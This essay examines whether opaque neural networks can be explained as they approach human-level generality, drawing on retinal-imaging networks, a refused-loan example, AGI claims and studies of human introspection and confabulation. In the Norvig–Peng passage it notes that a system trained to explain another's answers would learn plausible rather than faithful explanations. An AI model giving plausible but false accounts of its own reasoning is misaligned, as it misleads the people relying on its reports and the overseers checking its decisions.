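# Can opaque learned systems be made explainable, even at human-level generality?

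## The question and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers choose the general design and the examples, but nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an answer, and usually nobody can read those steps from the network afterwards. Some researchers expect to explain such systems in human terms however capable they become. Others think that a system as general as a person will be no more explainable than a person, and people are often wrong about how they reach their own conclusions.

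Photographs of the retina are a well-studied case. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million retinal images, and it learned to classify the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, it scores the two in the right order 97% of the time. Eye doctors were surprised, because they had not known the information was there. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, got an AUC of 0.93 from a second network, which clinicians built without writing any code, and they note that retina specialists cannot readily do the task. Heat maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affect the output, have not established what the networks respond to. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) write in *Association between fundus sex index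 and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that the features responsible "remain elusive".

Yamashita's group had an alternative that anyone can read, a regression on 42 measured features of the eye, such as the angles of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. It classifies 80.4% of people over 40 correctly. The paper compares this with "97% accuracy" for the network, but that figure is an AUC, not a share of correct answers, so the comparison overstates the gap. Korot's network got 86.5% right on data like its training data and 78.6% on photographs from another hospital.

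The mystery is only partial. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* used a network to generate hypotheses and confirmed five differences between male and female eyes on new data, including longer and more branched vessels in male eyes. It then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had started at chance and improved a great deal. The network therefore led people to real facts about eyes, but this doesn't show whether the network itself relies on them.

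### Opaque to whom

An *opaque learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from training and whose inner workings its makers and users cannot readily follow. Opacity is relative to whoever is trying to understand the system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) takes its definition from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations. On this definition, a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes an element to be something like a step on the way from input to output, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the output. Developers can print out every weight in a network, but they are still often the first to ask for an explanation, because they can rarely use a list of weights to explain anything.

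Humphreys also has a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, for systems whose relevant elements the agent cannot come to know. This impossibility is practical and depends on the agent's time, money and computing power, so a better method of analysis can make a system no longer essentially opaque.

Alan Turing (1950) proposed to build an intelligent machine by writing a simple "child" program and then teaching it. He expected that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Someone can therefore predict a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. A system can also be unpredictable to an observer even though its author understands it. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another,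 and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number. Turing understood the program because he had written it, but even a program that small was opaque to an outsider who saw only its replies.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a learned system to estimate risk from an applicant's income, age, home address and other records. The system rates one applicant high-risk, the bank turns her down, and she asks why. She could be asking for several different things.

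A *causal explanation* is an account of what produced the output. For example, her address may have raised the estimate above the bank's limit because earlier borrowers from her district had often defaulted. We can test this claim by changing only the address and checking whether the estimate falls.

A *justification* is an account of why the output is right or acceptable, whatever produced it. The bank might point out that her debts are large for her income and that people in that position often fail to repay. This could be true and a good reason to refuse her even if her debts had no effect on the estimate. Ordinary language uses "explanation" for both kinds of account. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) starts from a dictionary entry that defines an explanation as, among other things, "a reason or justification".

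A *self-report* is what a person or a model says about how it reached its own answer. A loan officer's account of how he made a decision is a self-report, and so is a language model's account of a decision it made in his place. A self-report is a claim about what caused the answer, and it can be false.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the output, and *plausible* if the listener finds it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gave the example of a refused loan in a 2017 talk covered in TechCentral.ie's *Google’s research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017). The applicant is told that she had too little collateral. That may be the real reason, or the real reason may be the colour of her skin, and she cannot tell which from the explanation.

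Norvig said psychologists have found that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this explanation may not be the true one. Machine learning might end up the same way, he suggested, with one system trained to answer and another trained to explain. He put more weight on checking outputs than on explanations, either by looking for bias across many decisions or by altering an input slightly to see whether the answer changes. The second check is already a modest form of causal explanation, and it doesn't require examining the network's internals.

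In *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, a post on the blog Simply Statistics, Roger Peng (2017) accepted Norvig's remark about people but rejected the rest. He asked why, if a second, more explainable model can predict the outcome, we wouldn't use that one in the first place. He also argued that society has ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but no agreed way to do so for machines, and that in Norvig's picture the machines do all the learning while people learn nothing.

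Peng's first point has some support in practice. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules. But the point assumes that the explaining system could make the predictions by itself. If it is given the first system's answer, it only has to produce an explanation that fits. This answers Peng's point but creates a worse problem for Norvig, because a system trained this way learns to give plausible explanations, whether or not they are true. Peng's last point seems too pessimistic, since ophthalmologists have learned new features of the eye from a network.

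An explanation has to suit the person who gets it as well as be faithful. In Zednik's version of the loan case, a bank teller needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer needs to know the internal variables that connect the inputs to the output. Doran and colleagues draw a comparison with a doctor, who tells a patient the main indications behind a diagnosis but takes a colleague through the technical reasoning. The patient's explanation can be faithful even though it leaves a lot out.

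### The skeptical argument

In *The limits of explainability* (2018), Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, presents the skeptical view sympathetically. He starts from work by Josh Tenenbaum's group at MIT, which hypothesizes that the brain contains something like a physics engine that makes rough guesses about whether a stack of blocks will fall. Infants seem to train this engine by piling up blocks and knocking over cups, long before they can describe any of it. An expert skier cannot explain what she does, and nobody learns to ski from written instructions. Ito concludes that if machines learn similar intuitive models, they may suggest things that they cannot at first explain, or things too complex for people to comprehend with current theories and tools.

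That conclusion contains two separate worries, and the skeptical case is clearer with each of them set out as its own argument. The first reasons from people to machines:

1. People often cannot give a faithful account of how they reached a judgement or performed a skill.
2. Skills of this kind, such as seeing, balancing or reading a face, make up much of what makes people generally competent.
3. A machine with human-level generality will have skills of the same kind, and will have acquired them by learning.
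4. Such skills resist explanation in any system that has them.
5. So a machine with human-level generality will be no more explainable than a person.

An optimist has to deny only one of the four premises. Psychologists have tested the first in experiments on adults, and it has considerable support. The fourth looks much weaker, because it treats a limit on self-report as a limit on causal explanation. A skier may be unable to say how she turns, but a researcher with cameras and force sensors might still find out. Networks are far easier to study than skiers, because a researcher can record every unit, remove any part and run the same input again. The Nautilus article describes the computer scientist Jason Yosinski using only code to watch a single artificial neuron respond to his face, whereas discovering similar cells in human brains had taken techniques like positron emission tomography.

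The argument is stronger against people who hope to explain machines by asking them, because they also have to show that a machine's self-reports can be faithful where a person's are not.

The other worry is about size and strangeness, and it would stand even if people were perfect at explaining themselves:

6. A system that is competent across the human range must contain an enormous amount of learned detail.
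7. For a system like that, at least one of the following is true: no faithful account of it is short enough for a person to follow; a short account exists, but nobody could find it and tell it from false ones; or the account depends on concepts that people cannot grasp.
8. An explanation for people has to be faithful, short enough, discoverable and graspable.
9. So no explanation for people of such a system is possible.

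The optimist has a harder job here, because they have to deny every alternative in premise 7, while the skeptic needs only one to be true.

Each has some support. Yosinski said that to understand AlexNet, an image classifier with over 60 million weights, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers", and current language models are thousands of times larger. According to an old dictum, the visual system may have no simpler model than itself, which is an argument about compression. On discovery, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that a complex model can be explained in many ways: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

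In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to evolve a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. Some of its components were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. After several experiments, Thompson found that these components worked through electromagnetic interference with their neighbours. No engineer would have designed the circuit that way, but the explanation fits in a sentence, so a very strange system can still be understandable. The circuit was tiny, though, and is weak evidence about whether large systems can be understood.

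Optimists can also question the scope of the conclusion. Even if no person could follow an account of the bank's whole system, every refusal might still have a short and faithful explanation. That explanation is all the applicant needs, but a regulator who wants to know what the system will do with applicants unlike any it has processed needs something closer to an account of the whole system.

### What "human-level" means, and how near it is

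Human-level generality here means competence across about the range of tasks that people can do or learn. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ enormously and each is adapted to a narrow range of tasks. It concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and no basis for a theory. The objection seems right, but it matters little here because the skeptical argument is itself a comparison with people. Anyone making that comparison still has to specify which people and which tasks.

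Proposed definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on how broad a system's abilities must be and how skilled it must be. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google researchers, requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scored GPT-5 at 57%, but newer models have made that figure obsolete. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes Google DeepMind's levels, which compare a system with people skilled at each task. At the "competent" level, an AGI outperforms half of those people across a wide range of non-physical work.

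In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He gave no definition or test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no generally accepted test exists. But the review also lists striking results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

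Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It also reports that the proof had passed the main independent technical checks by 27 November, though the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved. In the terms of the loan case, those lines are a justification, because they give a reason to accept the theorem but don't explain how Claude came to any part of it.

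Results on everyday work are more modest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates that in October, without human intervention, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he judges Anthropic's newest model "almost" there, with gaps in taste and judgement that it does not detect by itself. Physical work is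 further off. In El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

For the dispute about explanation, the most useful threshold is a system that matches skilled people at nearly all computer work and can learn new kinds of it as they do. "The long run" means the time from that point on, whether or not robots have matched people's physical skills. That point may not be far off. Inc. Russia reports that in November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

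## How accurately adults explain their own choices

The argument from people to machines assumes that people often cannot accurately explain how they reached a judgement. In the classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments, added several of their own, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Later experiments have narrowed that conclusion considerably, and the open question is now which choices people can explain.

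### Stockings and detergent

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passing shoppers which pair was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when he asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference. Knit and weave are sensible reasons to prefer a pair of stockings, but they cannot explain a preference among identical pairs.

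Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident and weren't sure why it occurs. They suggest that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen everything. If so, a shopper could describe her comparisons truthfully without knowing that their order affected the result. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, relies on a similar distinction. It argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process itself, and that skeptics wrongly test it on the causes of that process. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a causal explanation. If a loan officer's refusals depend on the order of the files on his desk, an account that omits the order leaves out something the applicant would want to know, however carefully the officer observed himself deliberating.

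In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers had chosen some pairs to influence the answers. For example, they expected learning "ocean–moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

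Some of the students may have been right about their reasons. On these averages, about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it without the cue, so for any one of them the mother's detergent could have been the real reason. The group as a whole left out a real influence, but we can't tell which students were wrong. Asking them directly about the word pairs didn't help much. About a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but for some words nobody agreed, and for others more than twice as many agreed as the cue had probably influenced.

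People also made the opposite mistake, citing influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

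The two psychologists admit that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. That is some evidence that everyone is guessing, but it doesn't make the situations typical of everyday choices, so we shouldn't use the failure rates to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

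### Ready-made theories

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people can answer such questions fluently without knowing the answers because they explain themselves much as they would explain someone else. People draw on theories about what causes what, many of them from their culture, and pick a cause that seems plausible. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no one he strongly dislikes was there, which is his only advantage over an outsider.

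A self-report is therefore correct when the person's theory happens to fit the case, which will be often if their theories are good. Because accuracy alone cannot show that people observe their own reasoning, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test. They would count a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than the guess of an observer who had a general description of the situation. Researchers still use versions of this *observer test* to look for *privileged access*, which is knowledge of one's own processes that an observer of the same behaviour could not infer. They have begun to apply the test to language models.

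Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had already run the test. Women read a long file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, estimated the same influences from a brief description of each detail.

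For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the observers did just as well, at 0.98. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers follow the same pattern exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.) For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Two of the five details were academic credentials and whether the rater expected to meet the person. Most people in this culture know that credentials affect judgements of intelligence, but fewer know that we tend to rate someone more favourably when we expect to meet them.

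These results fit the theory well, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares group averages over only five details, so it can't show whether any particular woman knew what had influenced her. Participants beating the observers would also be evidence of privileged access, but a tie shows much less, because participants might have looked inward and found the same answer that the observers guessed. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the comparison confounded. They argued too that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their data don't hold up once one allows for demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to say what an experimenter seems to expect.

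Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know the causes of their judgements, but accepted that they know a great deal about the *contents* of their own minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. An experiment published by the psychologist Norman Maier in 1931 shows the difference. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, and only after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. He probably had, and he was better placed than anyone else to know, but his report of an image that came to him on the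 way to the solution doesn't explain where the solution came from.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

The clearest cases of false explanation come from patients with a *split brain*, because researchers know exactly what each half of the brain has seen. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves connecting the two halves. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. When they asked him to explain, he said the claw went with the chicken and you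 need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. The case shows that a person can explain something fluently without having access to the real cause or sensing that anything is missing. It can't show how often other people do this, because surgery had cut off information the patient needed.

In 2005 a group at Lund University looked for something similar in people with intact brains. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 choices, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at once, and later questioning brought the total to 26%. The group called the failure to notice *choice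 blindness*. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reported a similar detection rate, 27.5%, with 80 new participants. One of them, given a rejected photograph, explained the choice by saying that the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend.

How often people notice that their choice has been swapped depends on what they are choosing between. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.

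Johansson and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave for swapped faces with the reasons they gave for faces they had really chosen. In the first experiment, raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. In the second, the researchers analysed word use and found very few differences. The answers could sound alike even if the reasons for real choices were true, because in both situations people are looking at a face and describing what is attractive about it. The similarity therefore doesn't show that people invent the reasons for their real choices too.

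Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment and added an interview after one of the three swaps. The interviewer gave the photograph back face down and helped the participant relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what they had seen, heard and felt, and brought them back to that moment whenever they drifted into general justifications. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

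The result is usually compared with the original experiment, where participants missed 79.6% of swaps, not counting trials after a participant's first detection. A fairer comparison is with the original participants who, like Petitmengin's, could take as long as they liked over each choice. They missed 72%. The improvement is large on either comparison, but its cause is unclear. The interview made people spend time recalling the face they had chosen before they looked at the other one, and this alone might have made the swap obvious. Recognising the face you chose is also different from knowing why you chose it. The result is therefore good evidence that choice blindness is fragile, but much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that people can learn to access their decision processes.

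People may also notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. Participants reported about 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the manipulation and showed them all the pairs, they identified 84% of the swapped ones and rarely picked pairs that had not been swapped. The gap was especially wide for the first swap, which ten people reported when it happened and 31 identified afterwards.

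Ten participants didn't mention any swap during the experiment, but afterwards they identified about as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. If their accounts are accurate, they knew they hadn't chosen the picture and did what the experiment seemed to require, so they weren't confabulating.

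A memory test can't establish when people noticed a swap, because some may have worked it out only after they heard about the manipulation. The researchers therefore also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. They widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even when participants said nothing at the time. But for swaps that people never reported, during the experiment or after it, the increase was not statistically significant, with only 16 usable trials of this kind. Some real blindness may therefore remain. The set-up also made swaps easy to catch, because participants looked at each picture for five seconds and nobody used sleight of hand to give them the wrong photograph. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of hidden detection conclusive. That is fair for their own experiment, but the evidence doesn't show how many of the original Lund participants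 noticed a swap without saying so.

### Checking reported reasons against 100 choices

Choice blindness experiments show whether people remember what they chose, or will admit to remembering, but not how accurate their ordinary explanations are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy directly in five studies with 1,144 participants, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*.

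In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described the homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

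The researchers then estimated from the choices alone how much each attribute had really mattered. Their basic model gives every home a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Each *a* is the home's value on one attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that this person gives to the attribute, from −1 to 1. The person usually picks the home with the higher score, and does so more reliably when the gap is bigger:

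probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(score of A − score of B)))

The number β represents how consistently the person follows the scores. A computer finds the fitted weights, which are the ones that best match the 100 choices.

Take an invented renter and only four attributes. Suppose she keeps having to choose between a large home on a noisy street and a small home on a quiet one, with everything else equal and the same difference on both scales. If she takes the large home somewhat more often, her fitted weight for size will come out somewhat higher than her weight for quiet. Here are her fitted weights, with two reports that she might give:

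| Attribute | Fitted weight | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Garden | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the first report, she ranks quiet slightly above size and overstates how much the kitchen mattered, but the overall pattern is right, and her reported weights have a correlation of 0.90 with her fitted weights. In the second, she claims the kitchen mattered most, and the correlation is −0.59. Correlation compares only the pattern of the weights, so someone who reported exactly half of every fitted weight would still get a perfect correlation. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which is 0.15 for the first report.

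The real participants' reports were about as accurate as our renter's first report. Their correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The average gaps were 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. The researchers had asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three scientists predicted 0.80, while none predicted more.

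About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it to get a correlation close to 1. Without them, the averages drop only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

This accuracy is still compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because people might have good theories about what renters want, or might infer their own weights from the choices they remember making. In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore ran a much tougher observer test than the one with the job applicant. They paired each new participant, the observer, with an earlier participant. The observer went through all 100 of the earlier participant's choices, pressed the same buttons, and then reported that person's weights. Only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy.

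They still did better than their observers. Their average correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. An outsider can therefore infer quite a lot from someone's choices, but the person who made them knows more. Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a summary of the situation, so a tie with them could have many explanations. The observers here had the whole record of behaviour and a financial incentive to study it, so their lower correlations are the best evidence so far that adults have some privileged access to how they choose.

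This doesn't prove that people observe their own decisions as they happen. A participant might have known for years that she hates small homes and reported that. Morris and colleagues reasoned that if such prior beliefs explained the advantage, observers of similar age and background should do better, and people with more experience of renting or choosing films should report their weights more accurately. They found neither pattern. These are rough checks, since two people of the same age and background can want very different homes, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out this explanation. Nisbett and Wilson could also reply that they always accepted that people know their own preferences and intentions. If a participant decides at the start to choose by size, her later report may be a memory of that intention.

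People knew less about their *method*, meaning how they turned weights into a choice. The researchers considered three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, counting every attribute that matters equally, and considering only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some of these can be combined, which gives six possible methods, including the full calculation with no shortcuts. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full calculation. Earlier experiments had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were. Participants named the best-fitting method 35%, 36% and 47% of the time in the three studies, well above the 17% expected from guessing. They again did better than the observers, but most still got at least part of their method wrong.

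The task favoured accurate reports in several ways. The attributes were in a labelled table, whereas the appeal of a real home may depend on things nobody has listed. The instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, although not that they would have to report it. Rental choices are also less embarrassing than, say, choices between job applicants, where people may not want to know or admit what influenced them. Separately, the fitted weights are estimates from a model that assumes a person's weights stay the same over 100 choices and that attributes don't interact. Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the model would mostly add noise and make people look less accurate than they are, which seems plausible.

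A bigger limitation is that the task never tested for hidden influences. Every influence in the model was a sensible reason for choosing a home, and the researchers shuffled the order of the options so that position couldn't distort the results. The shoppers in the stocking study would probably have done well at this task, and Morris's renters might well have missed the effect of position when choosing stockings. So the two findings are compatible. People can often say how much the reasons they considered mattered, but they often can't detect influences they never considered as reasons.

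### When to believe a self-report

Nisbett and Wilson expected many self-reports to be accurate. They thought people would be right when the real influence is easy to notice and remember, when it seems a plausible cause of the choice, and when few other plausible causes compete with it. Later evidence has supported these conditions better than their general pessimism. The rental task meets the first two conditions almost perfectly. The position of a pair of stockings on a table fails the second, because it seems an absurd reason to think the pair is better made.

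Nisbett and Wilson predicted that the longer people wait before explaining a choice, the more they will forget and the more their explanation will resemble a stock answer. In most of the experiments here, people explained their choices within minutes, so the results may overestimate the accuracy of explanations given weeks later.

Adults should explain their choices more accurately when they follow explicit rules. Studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers found serious discrepancies between the weights these experts said they gave to different factors and the weights inferred from their judgements, but almost all the studies found some match. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the match to training, since experts can recite the rules they learned without observing themselves. For a faithful explanation, it doesn't much matter whether the expert found the rule by introspection or in a manual,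 as long as he actually followed it.

People's confidence in their explanations is a poor guide to how accurate those explanations are. In the rental and film studies, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel certain about a cause when it is salient and plausible, whether or not it had any effect.

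The skeptic's first premise is therefore true of only some judgements. A loan officer who follows a written policy on income and debt, and explains a refusal the same afternoon, will probably get the main reasons right. He is much less likely to mention the applicant's tone of voice or the unusually strong application he read just before hers, even if either influenced him.

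## Children's skills and their ability to explain them

Children start out much worse than adults at explaining what they do. They can walk, talk and stack blocks long before they can say how, which is why Ito used infants to argue that learning machines may be hard to explain. But children learn to explain many of their skills, and psychologists have recorded some of that progress on individual problems. How children close the gap between skill and explanation matters because the skeptic's argument holds only if the gap is permanent or at least reappears in machines.

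### Doing it right and describing it wrong

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget collected cases of children who did something well and then misdescribed it. In one task in his book *The Grasp of Consciousness* (1974), a child whirls a ball on a string and lets go so that it hits a box. The ball flies off at a tangent to its circle, so the child has to let go when it is out to one side, a quarter turn before it lines up with the box. Many young children do this but then say they let go when the ball was directly in front of them, facing the box. In another task, children crawl across the floor and then describe how they moved their hands and feet. The younger ones often describe an order they didn't use, such as both hands followed by both feet.

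Piaget thought that children first notice the goal of an action and whether they reached it, and only later how they did it. Until then, they describe what they did based on their beliefs about how the action must work. A child who thinks a ball has to start opposite its target will report releasing it there. This is very close to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which adults explain a choice by picking a cause that seems plausible. But older children usually describe both actions correctly. Piaget also relied on open-ended interviews and gave few statistics, so his book is better evidence that the mismatch occurs than of how common it is or how long it lasts.

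In an experiment published in 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern measured how long children use a strategy before they report using it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes the experiment in detail. They gave German second graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5. A child can work through the addition and subtraction, or notice that the fives cancel and answer 18. Of the 39 children, the 31 who didn't use this shortcut in the first session continued weekly until they had done eight sessions. After each problem the child explained how they had solved it, while the researchers timed the answer and filmed any signs of calculation. Sometimes a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and still claimed to have added and subtracted. The researchers counted these answers as unconscious uses of the shortcut.

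Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported it. Answer times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unconscious shortcut to less than three seconds on that problem. The false reports didn't last long. Within five trials of first using the shortcut, 80% of the children described it correctly, so they clearly had the words for it. In the group that practised mostly on problems where the numbers cancel, the unconscious shortcut accounted for 80% of answers on the three problems just before a child first reported it, compared with 9% in the experiment as a whole.

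Some of the children may have known about the shortcut and kept quiet because they thought they were expected to do the arithmetic at school. They might have needed a few correct answers before admitting that they used the shortcut. The timings can't rule this out, so "unconscious" is an interpretation. Either way, the researchers had a good causal explanation from timings and video when the child's own report was wrong.

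Siegler and Roberto Araya later built a computer simulation that reproduces the delay. The simulation can describe a strategy only when the strategy's activation passes a threshold, and it calculates activation with a simple rule:

activation = number of uses × average solution time

Suppose the threshold is 10, calculation takes 12 seconds and the shortcut takes 2. The simulation can describe calculation after using it once, because 1 × 12 is more than 10. It can't describe the shortcut until the sixth use, because 5 × 2 is only 10. The simulation found the shortcut in all 50 runs, and in 81% of them it used the shortcut for a time without being able to report it. A simple delay could therefore be enough to produce the children's behaviour. This is weak evidence that children work this way, because Siegler and Araya designed the rule to fit the data. They also built the simulation to describe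 the shortcut correctly once it passes the threshold, whereas with a real child or machine, the main thing we want to know is whether the description will be correct.

### What a three-year-old believed a minute ago

Young children can also be wrong about their own past beliefs, which seem much easier to report than a method. In *Children's understanding of representational change*, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington (1988) showed children aged three to five a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was in it before it was opened. Many of the three-year-olds said pencils. They often gave the same answer when the researchers asked what another child, who hadn't looked inside, would think was there. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain their mistake about their own beliefs, because they could remember past facts about the world, such as which of two objects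 had been inside a toy house before the researchers swapped them.

In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik argues that adults feel they know their own beliefs directly and infer other people's, but that this feeling is an illusion. She says that at about the age of four, children start to understand beliefs as representations of the world that can be wrong, which changes what they say about their own minds and other people's. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (Wellman et al., 2001) combined 178 studies and found that children do about equally well on questions about their own false beliefs and someone else's. This result resembles the tie Nisbett and Bellows found between raters and observers, and it has the same weakness, since two abilities can improve at the same age without being the same ability.

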